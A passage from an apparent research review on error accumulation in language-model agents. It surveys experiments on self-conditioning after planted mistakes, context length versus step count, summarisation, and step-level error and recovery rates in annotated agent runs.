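Asking the models to recheck their work was less successful. Before each turn, Sinha and colleagues told the models to verify the previous total and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma3 models, which reasoned step by step, improved at first, but the rechecking filled their context and their accuracy collapsed earlier. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

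Prompting a model to write out its steps (chain of thought) didn't remove self-conditioning either. The Gemma3 models still became less accurate as the share of mistakes in their history rose. Taking a majority vote among parallel answers helped only slightly.

Thinking also let models do far more work in a single reply. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With at least 80% accuracy, the 2025 thinking models could add many more: 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about 0.01% per addition if it corrected none of its mistakes.

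### Why thinking might help

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in its context. Or the software around the model may protect it by deleting the reasoning from earlier turns, so that the model works out each new turn afresh. They found no references to earlier answers in the Qwen3 models' reasoning. The models must have used at least the latest total, though, because a turn counts as accurate only if the model adds the right number to that total.

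Sinha and colleagues' results count against training as a complete explanation, because the smaller Qwen3 models let users switch thinking off, and the same trained network self-conditions when they do. Training may still be necessary, but the model also has to do the reasoning. The chain-of-thought test can't settle this, because the Gemma3 models differed from the Qwen3 thinking models both in their training and in keeping their old reasoning in the context. When Sinha and colleagues removed that reasoning, the models copied the shorter format and stopped reasoning.

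A cleaner test would leave a thinking model's old reasoning in its history and plant mistakes there. If accuracy then fell, deleting the reasoning must have protected the model. If accuracy held up, training would be the better explanation. The answer matters for agents whose software keeps earlier reasoning in the context throughout a run.

The software deletes nothing within a single stretch of reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this case by taking questions that a model had answered correctly, altering one step of its reasoning and making it continue from there. The model corrected the mistake in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without correcting it in 45%, and gave a wrong answer in 28%. Most of the planted mistakes did not lead to a wrong answer, but the test used only questions that the model could already answer.

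### A mistake that persists without multiplying

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, nearly repeated the running-sum experiment, again with a Qwen3 model in non-thinking mode. In each of 400 steps, Qwen3-8B processed one record of a ledger and wrote down how many records it had processed so far. Without interference, the count was right in all 8,000 steps of 20 runs. Serval then raised the count in one of the model's replies by 10, around step 100. Sixteen to twenty steps later, the count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. When Serval stated the correct count before every later message, the model returned to it within two steps.

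Each of those later counts was a correct update by the measure Sinha and colleagues used, because the model added one every time. The planted mistake persisted but did not make new mistakes more common. This doesn't contradict self-conditioning, because adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding it, and a single mistake after about 100 correct replies leaves the history almost free of mistakes.

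### When the model tries the same question again

Each turn of the running-sum task requires a new total, so an old answer is rarely a plausible one to copy. When an agent retries a failed step, however, its context contains a wrong answer to the same question, and thinking offers less protection against that mistake.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. Strong open models had written the wrong solutions, and the researchers chose problems that those models solved only some of the time. The table shows some of the results on 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

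| Model | No earlier attempt | One wrong attempt | Two wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The strongest models lost only a few points, and on the AIME 2024 problems a single wrong attempt barely affected GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3-32B lost more than 20 points, although thinking had protected the Qwen3 models in the running-sum task.

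Most models did worse with a wrong earlier attempt in the prompt, even when the prompt stated that the attempt was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B remained much less accurate even when it had correctly judged the attempt to be wrong. NVIDIA's Nemotron models partly recovered when they had judged it correctly, and sometimes did better than without any attempt. Cheng and colleagues also studied the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong attempt than solutions written from scratch were, which showed that the models were reusing parts of the reasoning and not just copying the answer.

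Models lose more accuracy when their history contains more wrong answers. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) had a user ask the same question repeatedly and planted the same wrong answer in each of the model's earlier replies. For three small models, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong reply and by 24% to 62% after five. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, seven small models gave the planted answer in 75% to 99% of their mistakes after ten repetitions, compared with about a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Wrong attempts in the history also affected larger models, lowering the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37% on spatial mathematics problems.

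*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes how a "yes" or "no" in a model's previous reply also steers its answer to the next question, even when that question is different and the conversation contains no instruction to be consistent.

### Do planted mistakes resemble natural ones?

Planting mistakes at random rules out the possibility that a hard task caused both the early mistakes and the late ones. But a planted mistake may not affect a model the way its own mistakes would.

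Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that models handled inserted mistakes much better than natural ones. They trained small models on worked multiplications and Sudoku puzzles in which a program had inserted mistakes, each followed by a correction. In Sudoku, a Qwen2.5 model then recognised 94% of inserted mistakes but only 8% of natural ones, which came from a version trained without insertions. In multiplication, it recognised 78% of natural mistakes but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the inserted ones.

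The wording of the mistakes does not explain the gap. In multiplication, the program exactly reproduced over 95% of a sample of natural mistakes within 10,000 attempts. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural mistakes depend on their context. A model errs where it rates a wrong step as plausible, and in the same context it may also fail to detect the mistake.

This could bias the running-sum result in either direction. A model might treat an obviously wrong total as a sign that the conversation is full of wrong answers, while a natural slip might not have that effect. But a model that has misread a dictionary entry may repeat the misreading every time the word comes up, which random errors would not reproduce. One could test this by comparing how a model continues from its own faulty history and from a planted one with the same number of mistakes in the same places.

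Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their task is artificial. They also read descriptions of agents' failures on three more realistic tasks: ALFWorld, the household text game; GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of their own earlier output. They estimate that about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA resembled self-conditioning.

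These figures are weak evidence that early mistakes cause later ones. All the runs had failed, so they couldn't be compared with successful ones, and nobody replayed them with the early mistakes removed. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rephrasing its search and paging through irrelevant results. It may have done so because of its earlier searches, or because it didn't know a better one. Sinha and colleagues themselves warn that judging whether a step is correct in these tasks is subjective.

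### When the mistake is also in the world

In the running-sum task, the total exists only in the history, so correcting the history corrects the total. An agent's mistake often has effects outside the history, such as a wrong entry in a database, and correcting the history does not undo them.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 319 unfinished runs of a planning task in which another model had saved a wrong value, and had one of these two models continue each run. They measured recovery as the share of the next few entries, usually including the wrong one, that ended up right. With the history unchanged, recovery was 50%. When they rewrote the history to show the agent saving the right value, but left the wrong one in the plan, recovery fell to 44%.

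Telling the agent about the mistake worked much better than rewriting the step. When Pakhomov and colleagues left the mistake in the history and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value, recovery rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. The note came from the user, whereas the rewritten step appeared as the agent's own action, so the difference between the two methods may not be due to honesty alone. Writing the note also required someone to know the correct value.

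A second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped each run just after the agent changed a database. They then varied whether the change had happened and whether the message in the history reported success or failure. The table gives the share of tasks that the two models went on to complete.

| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
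|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

In both columns, the models did better with the true message. Six other models from OpenAI, Google and xAI were also tested. For six of the eight models, the effect of a success message clearly depended on whether the change had happened. Only the failure message stated that no data had changed, so the messages differed in detail as well as truth.

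The earlier calculation assumed that when a check catches a wrong step and the system replaces it, no trace of the mistake remains. For an agent, this requires undoing the action as well as editing the record of it.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, that had just made a faulty tool call and received an error message. Among four possible next calls, the probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Most of the increase came from having the text of the call in the context, and the increase was nearly as large when a neutral reply replaced the error message.

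Removing the faulty call from the history made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the context that had led it to make the call. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help either. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect and stopped exact repeats when the model always chose its most likely output. Gumaan's models are much smaller than those that usually run agents, and the copied text had less influence as model size increased.

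### Training models to recover

Several groups have tried to remove the effect through training, with mixed results. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to check an earlier attempt and start over if it was wrong. On AIME 2024 problems with one wrong attempt in the context, accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached with no attempt in the context. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose by only two points. The trained model also made less use of earlier attempts that were correct.

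Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on conversations with planted mistakes. On test questions that also contained planted mistakes, these models were on average 43% more accurate than models given the same training without planted mistakes. Qwen3-4B improved from 47% to 65% on tests of social reasoning but did not improve on tests of logic. The training also did not reliably help models recover from their own wrong answers over several attempts, which is the case that matters for an agent. One would expect this from Wu and colleagues' results with inserted mistakes.

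Training on a model's natural failures avoids the mismatch. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a method that starts reinforcement learning partway through failed reasoning, so that the model practises recovering. In a test of recovery, each model continued from wrong answers to mathematics questions that had been cut off at various points. Models trained with this method recovered better from misleading beginnings.

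*DeLoop* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that repeat an action and get the same result. Summarising the history, a common way to save space, had raised the share of such loops for Qwen3-8B from 29.0% to 57.3% on a set of coding tasks. The method collects cases in which the agent broke out of a loop and trains the agent to prefer the action that broke the loop over the repeated one. After training, loops fell to 6.1%, and the agent needed about a third as many steps per task. Qwen3-8B completed about as many tasks as before, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions completed about seven percentage points more.

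## Experiments that separate context length from the number of steps

In an ordinary run, the context grows with every step, so a drop in accuracy late in the run could come from the length of the text or from the number of dependent steps (steps that build on earlier results). Deleting old text should help if length is the cause, but if the number of dependent steps is the cause, it leaves the difficulty in place and may remove something the agent needs.

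### Adding text without adding steps

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened problems that models could already solve. They put each problem's evidence at the start of the prompt and its question at the end, and inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. The problems included school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programs, and sums of three numbers from a list of 50.

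A model might fail such a test because it can't find the evidence. To check this, Du and colleagues separately asked two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short prompts. Across the five models in the study, they report losses of 13.9% to 85% as the input grew.

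The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues tried three further controls:

- They replaced the essays with blank spaces. Llama still lost 48% on the sums.
- They put the spaces first and the evidence right before the question. Llama still lost up to 20% and Mistral up to 17%.
- They masked the filler, so that the model could not read it but the evidence stayed equally far from the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy on the sums fell from 97% to 47%.

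Results for three commercial models were less consistent. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost seven points and Gemini gained six. A Claude model lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which they asked the model to recite the relevant evidence, then started a new prompt with only the recited text and the question. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to four points on a standard test of long documents. The method works only if the model can pick out what it needs before solving the problem.

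### Rival statements and attention

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length is the main cause, at least when the task is to look something up. A language model reads its context through attention, which gives every earlier token a score and divides a fixed total weight among them. If the evidence has score s* and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the evidence receives the share

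e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

If every filler token's attention score is 10 below the evidence's, the evidence keeps 69% of the attention weight even with ten thousand filler tokens. With no filler, a single competing token that scores as high as the evidence cuts the evidence's share to 50%.

Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the code. With neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with codes for randomly chosen nouns, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

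Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, five small models were 97% to 100% accurate without such a sentence and 25% to 52% accurate with at least one. Codes for other nouns made little difference at these lengths. However, Liu's prompts don't indicate which of two conflicting codes is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess.

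An agent's context also contains competing values like these, such as an old account balance or an earlier version of a file. The newest value is normally correct, so the agent usually has a way to choose between them. Outdated totals may still help explain why the smaller models in the running-sum experiment lost accuracy when their history contained no mistakes.

Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received in each of about 126,000 trials. That attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly the models did, compared with 2% to 8% for the length of the text. Liu did not alter the attention directly, so the relationship is a correlation, but it fits the idea that models fail when other text draws attention away from the evidence.

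Liu's results weaken two of Du and colleagues' controls. Masking 32,000 tokens of filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the lookup task by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Masking creates a long gap in token positions that never occurs in training, so the gap may explain the loss. Blank spaces are also unusual input. About 4,000 tokens of them lowered the same model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 59.1% to 36.0%, while ordinary neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

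The essay experiment is still valid, because the essays were ordinary text that did not contradict the evidence. Looking up a code also takes less reasoning than solving a mathematics problem, and Liu accepts that length may hurt reasoning. Length alone therefore probably lowers small models' accuracy on some tasks, but by less than the masking and blank-space results suggest.

### More steps in the same context

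Another approach is to keep the text the same and vary the number of steps a question needs. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) does this with logic programs, which are lists of facts ("Alice is trained") and rules ("anyone approved and trained may enter"). The model has to decide whether a given statement follows from the program. The depth of a question is the length of the longest chain of rules in its proof. Half of the statements can be proved, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

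In the main test, deeper questions came with longer programs, from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22. Depth and length were too closely correlated (0.97) for a statistical analysis to separate their effects reliably, though it attributed nearly all of the decline to length. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore wrote 50 programs of depth 10 and asked questions of every depth about each one. The table gives the average accuracy of four open models.

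| Depth of question | Accuracy, program only as long as needed | Median tokens | Accuracy, shared program of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% |

At depth 0, the longer program lowered accuracy by about 14 points. Within the shared programs, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered it by another 17. In the new analysis, increasing length by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.58, and increasing depth by one standard deviation multiplied them by 0.70. Both effects were clearly distinguishable from zero.

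When a question needs only part of the program, the rest consists of similar-looking rules and facts rather than neutral filler, and these may compete for attention. Depth also understates the amount of work. A typical program at depth 22 has about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts, and the main test required all of them, so a deeper question needs many more steps as well as a longer chain.

GPT-5.5, the strongest of the eight models in the main test, was still 67% accurate at depth 20, and Claude Opus 4.7 was close to guessing at depth 22. Most models increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved. When GPT-5.5 gave this answer wrongly, its reasoning summaries typically showed a correct start to the chain, followed by a false claim that a fact was missing from the program.

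*AgentLongBench* (2026) also concludes that length alone doesn't explain agents' failures. Models struggled to track values that changed over many steps. They also did worse when the answer was in dense tool output, even at the same total length.

### Shortening the context while keeping the steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) instead keeps the number of steps fixed and shortens the context. It covers nine models and 10,664 runs. In three of its four tasks, the model receives a series of operations and reports the result: it updates several account balances, follows a variable through a chain of assignments, or applies edits to a short string. Each problem had between 2 and 32 operations, and Mittal presented the same problems in three ways.

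| Version | What the model receives | Slope per doubling of operations | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 0.64 |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with recent history and a carried-over state | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Padded | All operations in one prompt | −0.40 | 0.67 |

The slopes are changes in the log odds of success. If a model succeeds 90% of the time with 2 operations, its success rate with 32 operations would be 61% under the natural slope and 36% under the compressed slope. Shortening the context made the decline steeper. The padded slope could not be distinguished from the natural one, though success started lower with padding.

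Mittal concludes that the decline is caused by the number of steps and not by the length of the context. An effect of the number of steps is plausible, since success fell with more operations in all three versions, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of context length. The "padded" version contains no extra text, so Mittal never lengthened a context while keeping the number of steps the same. A series of 32 short operations is also short compared with the inputs on which Du and colleagues' models failed. The compressed version shortened the context but also removed information, and Mittal suggests that models did worse because they lost the record of their own earlier reasoning.

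The choice of models also limits the result. The six open models range from 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters, and the three commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, are all small models from earlier generations. Mittal is the study's only author, but has released the code and raw runs for others to check.

### Does the first-error hazard rise?

In Mittal's longer runs, average per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, but reports that agents rarely recovered from an error, so the drop may only reflect earlier mistakes carried into later steps.

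Inherited errors could easily account for a fall of this size. If runs of 30 steps had a constant hazard of 10% and no recovery, per-step accuracy would average 0.59 over the first ten steps and 0.07 over the last ten. The fall that Mittal measured is much smaller, so either agents got many later steps right after an error, or the runs differed greatly in difficulty and the easy ones kept the late average up. The released data may allow the hazard to be measured directly.

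The success rates give mixed evidence. Mittal fitted three curves to the results for each combination of model and task: one with a constant error rate, one with a sudden collapse at some length, and a straight line. The constant-rate curve fitted best in 28 of 36 cases. None of the three represents an error rate that rises gently, so the constant-rate curve's good fit does not rule out a gentle rise.

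The fourth task points more clearly towards a rising hazard. An agent follows a hidden chain of links by calling a tool that reveals one link at a time. If the hazard is constant and errors are fatal, doubling the length of the chain should square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links, which would imply about 76% with 16, but the actual rate was 13%. Llama-3.3-70B went from 67% to zero, where squaring would give 45%. These rates could each come from as few as 15 runs. The context also grew with every link, so the task can't show whether context length or the number of steps was responsible. Some of the failures may also be formatting errors, because 21% of Mittal's runs contained a reply that the software could not interpret as a valid action, and that share increased with length.

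*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) assumes a hazard that rises steadily with the number of steps d:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

Here ε₀ is the starting error rate, γ is the rate at which attention decays, and L is the number of steps over which the model can keep track of its own state. The chance of completing d steps without an error is roughly e^(−ε₀d − γd²/(2L)). In a short run the d² term is small, so the curve looks much like one with a constant error rate per step. The study found only a modest effect from this term up to 60 steps. But it estimated ε₀ and γ from overall success rates and did not measure error rates in runs that were still correct.

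### Searches that end too early

Much of the context that web-search agents accumulate records failed searches. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four large open models on three sets of difficult questions. As runs got longer, the models more often gave up or offered a wrong answer while admitting doubt, long before their context was full. This happened even on questions that the same model usually answered correctly.

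A hard question can cause both a long run and a failure, so Xia and colleagues had another language model label each step by whether the agent was struggling, meaning it kept failing or made no progress. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length, those with a larger share of struggling steps were generally more likely to end in giving up or a doubtful wrong answer. Among runs with a similar share of struggling steps, longer ones also tended to end this way more often. Telling the model to keep searching hardly helped. On BrowseComp, a test that requires finding obscure facts on the web, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended this way without the instruction and 57.8% with it.

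Changing the context worked much better. Xia and colleagues tried seven methods. Three summarise the history, three delete old search results, and one hands parts of the search to a second agent, which returns only a summary. Comparing GLM-4.7's results under two of these methods with its results under the full history shows the trade-offs that came with the gains.

| Questions and method | Accuracy | Gave up or gave a doubtful wrong answer | No answer within the limits | Tool calls per run |
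|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, full history | 33.8% | 58.2% | 0% | 27.7 |
| BrowseComp, summary when the context reaches 32,000 tokens | 49.0% | 1.4% | 41.6% | 62.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, full history | 65.6% | 26.0% | 7.6% | 15.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, search results kept only for the last three turns | 80.2% | 18.4% | 0.1% | 28.2 |

Agents with a shorter context kept searching for longer, which accounts for part of the improvement. On BrowseComp, many runs in which the agent would have given up reached the turn limit instead. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that each search became more reliable. The experiment also shortened the context and removed failed attempts at the same time, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

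*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and course pages, and kept the instructions fixed while increasing the data from about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2's from 72% to 21.3%. More data also means more to read and combine, so the experiment doesn't test length alone. But agents explored too little. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most stopped making more tool calls as the data grew, although there was still more to read.

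### What the deleted text contained

Shortening the context helped in some experiments but hurt in Mittal's, most likely because the experiments removed different things. Du and colleagues removed essays unrelated to the question. Xia and colleagues removed old search results, many from unsuccessful attempts. Deleting old turns also helped in the running-sum task, because the model needed only the latest total. Mittal's compressed version replaced most of the history with a carried-over state, and anything missing or wrong in that state could affect every later operation.

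This explanation is inferred from experiments that also differ in their models and tasks. A direct test would delete equal amounts of irrelevant text, failed attempts and needed information, one at a time, from the same runs. Existing results suggest that irrelevant text is not always worth deleting, since neutral filler barely hurt retrieval in Liu's models.

If software summarizes earlier context to keep the total below a fixed length, context degradation can't keep raising the hazard as the number of steps grows. But each summary is a step that can go wrong, and a missing detail may go unnoticed until the agent needs it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, repeated summaries can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's coding software can therefore let the model keep notes and search its earlier context. Anthropic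 also reports that its model Claude Fable 5 improves its work on long tasks by using its own notes.

### Long contexts in the newest models

The 2026 frontier models have largely overcome the difficulty of finding information in a long text. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on long conversations that contain eight nearly identical requests. The model must reproduce the reply to a particular request, so the test measures its ability to tell similar passages apart as well as to handle length. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%, respectively.

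Tasks that combine many pieces of information remain harder. Agentpedia, a website about coding agents, quotes results from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, a test in which the prompt lists the connections in a large network. With a million-token prompt, the model scored 97.5 out of 100 at finding the nodes that link directly to a given node. It scored 79.4 when it had to explore outwards from a node over several links, down from 91.1 with a 256,000-token prompt.

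Longer chains of work reduce success even at context lengths where retrieval is nearly perfect. In *ProgramDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed features from web applications and asked nine coding agents to restore them by studying a working copy. Tasks ranged from one missing feature to a chain of eight, with later features depending on earlier ones. A run counted as a success only if every feature worked. As the chain grew from one feature to eight, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 100% to 64%, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 96% to 32%.

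If each of the eight repairs had succeeded 96% of the time once the earlier ones had succeeded, Claude Opus 5 would have completed 72% of the longest tasks. It completed fewer, which suggests that repairs became less reliable in longer chains. However, features at the end of a chain may be harder, and the 96% comes from only 50 tasks.

The agents' prompts also grew, from a median of 47,500 tokens per step with one missing feature to 107,500 with eight. To check whether longer prompts explained the decline, Kim and colleagues compared runs with similar prompt lengths. The table gives the success rate averaged over all nine agents.

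| Average prompt length | 1 feature | 2 features | 4 features | 6 features | 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 tokens | 82.6% | 77.1% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 24.2% |
| 80,000–120,000 tokens | 77.0% | 58.9% | 39.5% | 30.1% | 22.5% |
| 120,000–200,000 tokens | 54.5% | 68.8% | 33.3% | 25.4% | 23.1% |

At every prompt length, success fell steeply as the number of features increased. Success was lower with longer prompts on tasks with few features, but prompt length made almost no difference on tasks with eight. A struggling agent tends to take more steps and build up a longer context, which could make length look more harmful than it is. When Kim and colleagues compared runs of the same task, longer prompts were associated with slightly higher success.

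The agents also checked their work less thoroughly on longer tasks. They made about 61 observations of the applications when one feature was missing and 121 when eight were missing, so the number per missing feature fell from 61 to 15. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful agent, made twice as many observations per run as Claude Opus 5 and fewer than half as many edits. Some of the decline may therefore come from how agents divide their effort, which developers could change without making the models better at reading long contexts.

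## What step-by-step records of agent runs show

Experiments with planted mistakes and padded prompts isolate one cause at a time, but they don't measure how often mistakes follow one another in an agent's ordinary work. That requires reading whole runs and judging each step, which several groups did in 2026. Mistakes cluster strongly in their records, partly because some tasks are harder than others.

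### Error rates after right and wrong steps

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs. Agents fixed problems in real software in 565 runs, carried out command-line tasks in 1,851, and analysed biological data in 102. The software and command-line agents ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the newest agents probably make fewer mistakes. The team released 1,423 of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

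A step counted as wrong only if the agent committed to a decision rather than just reading something, the decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it led away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when annotators always agree, was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for where the first one was. Labels for the other steps came from existing datasets, which Rahman and colleagues checked and standardised. In the biology runs, they labelled only the first mistake.

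| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Error rate after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Wrong steps as a share of all steps | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Runs with no wrong step | 54% | 55% |

In both domains, an error was more than ten times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one.

### What the two-state chain leaves out

In the two-state chain, the error rate depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. If an agent starts as though its previous step was correct, the software-engineering rates give error rates of 3.0%, 4.1%, 4.5% and 4.7% over the first four steps, levelling off at 4.8%. With the computer-use rates, the error rate starts at 5.3%, reaches 11.0% by the sixth step and levels off at 11.2%. Runs averaged about 30 steps, so nearly all of the rise would happen in the first fifth of an average run.

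These long-run rates are close to the shares of wrong steps in the records, but the match is weak evidence for the chain. A run can't switch from right to wrong twice without switching back in between, so the numbers of switches in the two directions differ by at most one. This keeps the share of wrong steps close to the chain's long-run rate, whether or not older mistakes affect the next step.

The share of error-free runs is a better test of the chain, and the chain's predictions are too low. At an error rate of 3.0% per step, about 40% of software runs of average length would contain no mistakes, and at 5.3%, about 18% of computer-use runs would. The actual shares were 54% and 55%. Allowing for differences in run length raises the predictions, because short runs are more often error-free. But even if lengths varied as widely as in an exponential distribution, the chain would predict only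 37% for computer use.

The chain fails because a correct step does not return an agent to the error rate of a run with no mistakes so far. In the benchmark released by Rahman and colleagues, the first mistake came on average at step 17.8 of 27.8 in failed software runs and at step 12.4 of 34.8 in failed computer-use runs. If those averages hold for all runs with mistakes, the chance of a first mistake was roughly 2% per step in both domains. After a correct step in a run that already contained a mistake, the error rate was somewhere between 12% and 16%. So an agent's error rate depends on more than its latest step, or some runs are much more error-prone than others throughout.

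The annotators found no wrong step in 588 of the failed runs (43%). Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that build up gradually through several weak decisions, but some may instead contain mistakes that the annotators overlooked. Either way, the measured error rates are probably too low, and a limit on the rate of labelled mistakes would not guarantee that the agent succeeds.

### Fresh mistakes and inherited ones

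Some wrong steps only continue an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the model of clean, contaminated and failed runs, describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An annotator could count one mistake here or more than eighty, depending on whether each turn spent waiting counts as a mistake.

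Rahman and colleagues separated root errors, which are fresh mistakes, from cascade errors, which follow from an earlier one. A language model sorted the errors and agreed moderately with a second model (kappa 0.64). Root errors made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle and 39% in the last. Faulty reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes and 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repeats, accounted for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes.

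In failed runs, the total number of mistakes grew from the first third to the last, so agents did not necessarily make fewer root errors late in a run, even though root errors fell as a share of all mistakes. If the total grew by half, root errors were about as common in the last third as in the first, and if it grew by more, they became more common.

The percentages that Rahman and colleagues give for each family of mistakes also imply that about 45% of all mistakes were fresh ones (root errors), or nearly three per run that contained any mistake. After the first mistake, further root errors occurred at a rate of roughly 10% per step, about five times the hazard in clean runs. This estimate combines averages from different parts of the collection and relies on the language model's judgement of which mistakes were fresh. But it covers new failures, the kind that redundancy proofs need to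 limit.

### Recovery

Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the 1,122 runs in which they made a mistake. They did so in 72% of such runs in software engineering and 19% in computer use, but rarely in biology.

Rahman and colleagues trace this gap to feedback from the environment. In software engineering, a failing test or an error message exposes the mistake, and a passing test confirms the repair. A command line gives less of this help. Whether the agent noticed the mistake made little difference. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not their written reasoning acknowledged the mistake, and computer-use agents in 18% of runs if it did and 16% if it did not. (These figures cover the runs in which a language model could judge the agent's reasoning.)

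The records can't confirm this plausible explanation because the two domains differ in more than feedback. Computer-use runs with a mistake contained 7.5 wrong steps on average, compared with 2.8 in software engineering, so their agents may have been in states that were harder to recover from. Mistakes also came earlier in computer-use runs. A direct experiment would give the same agents the same tasks and hide the test results from some of them. Rahman and colleagues call the recovery findings and the comparison between domains directional.

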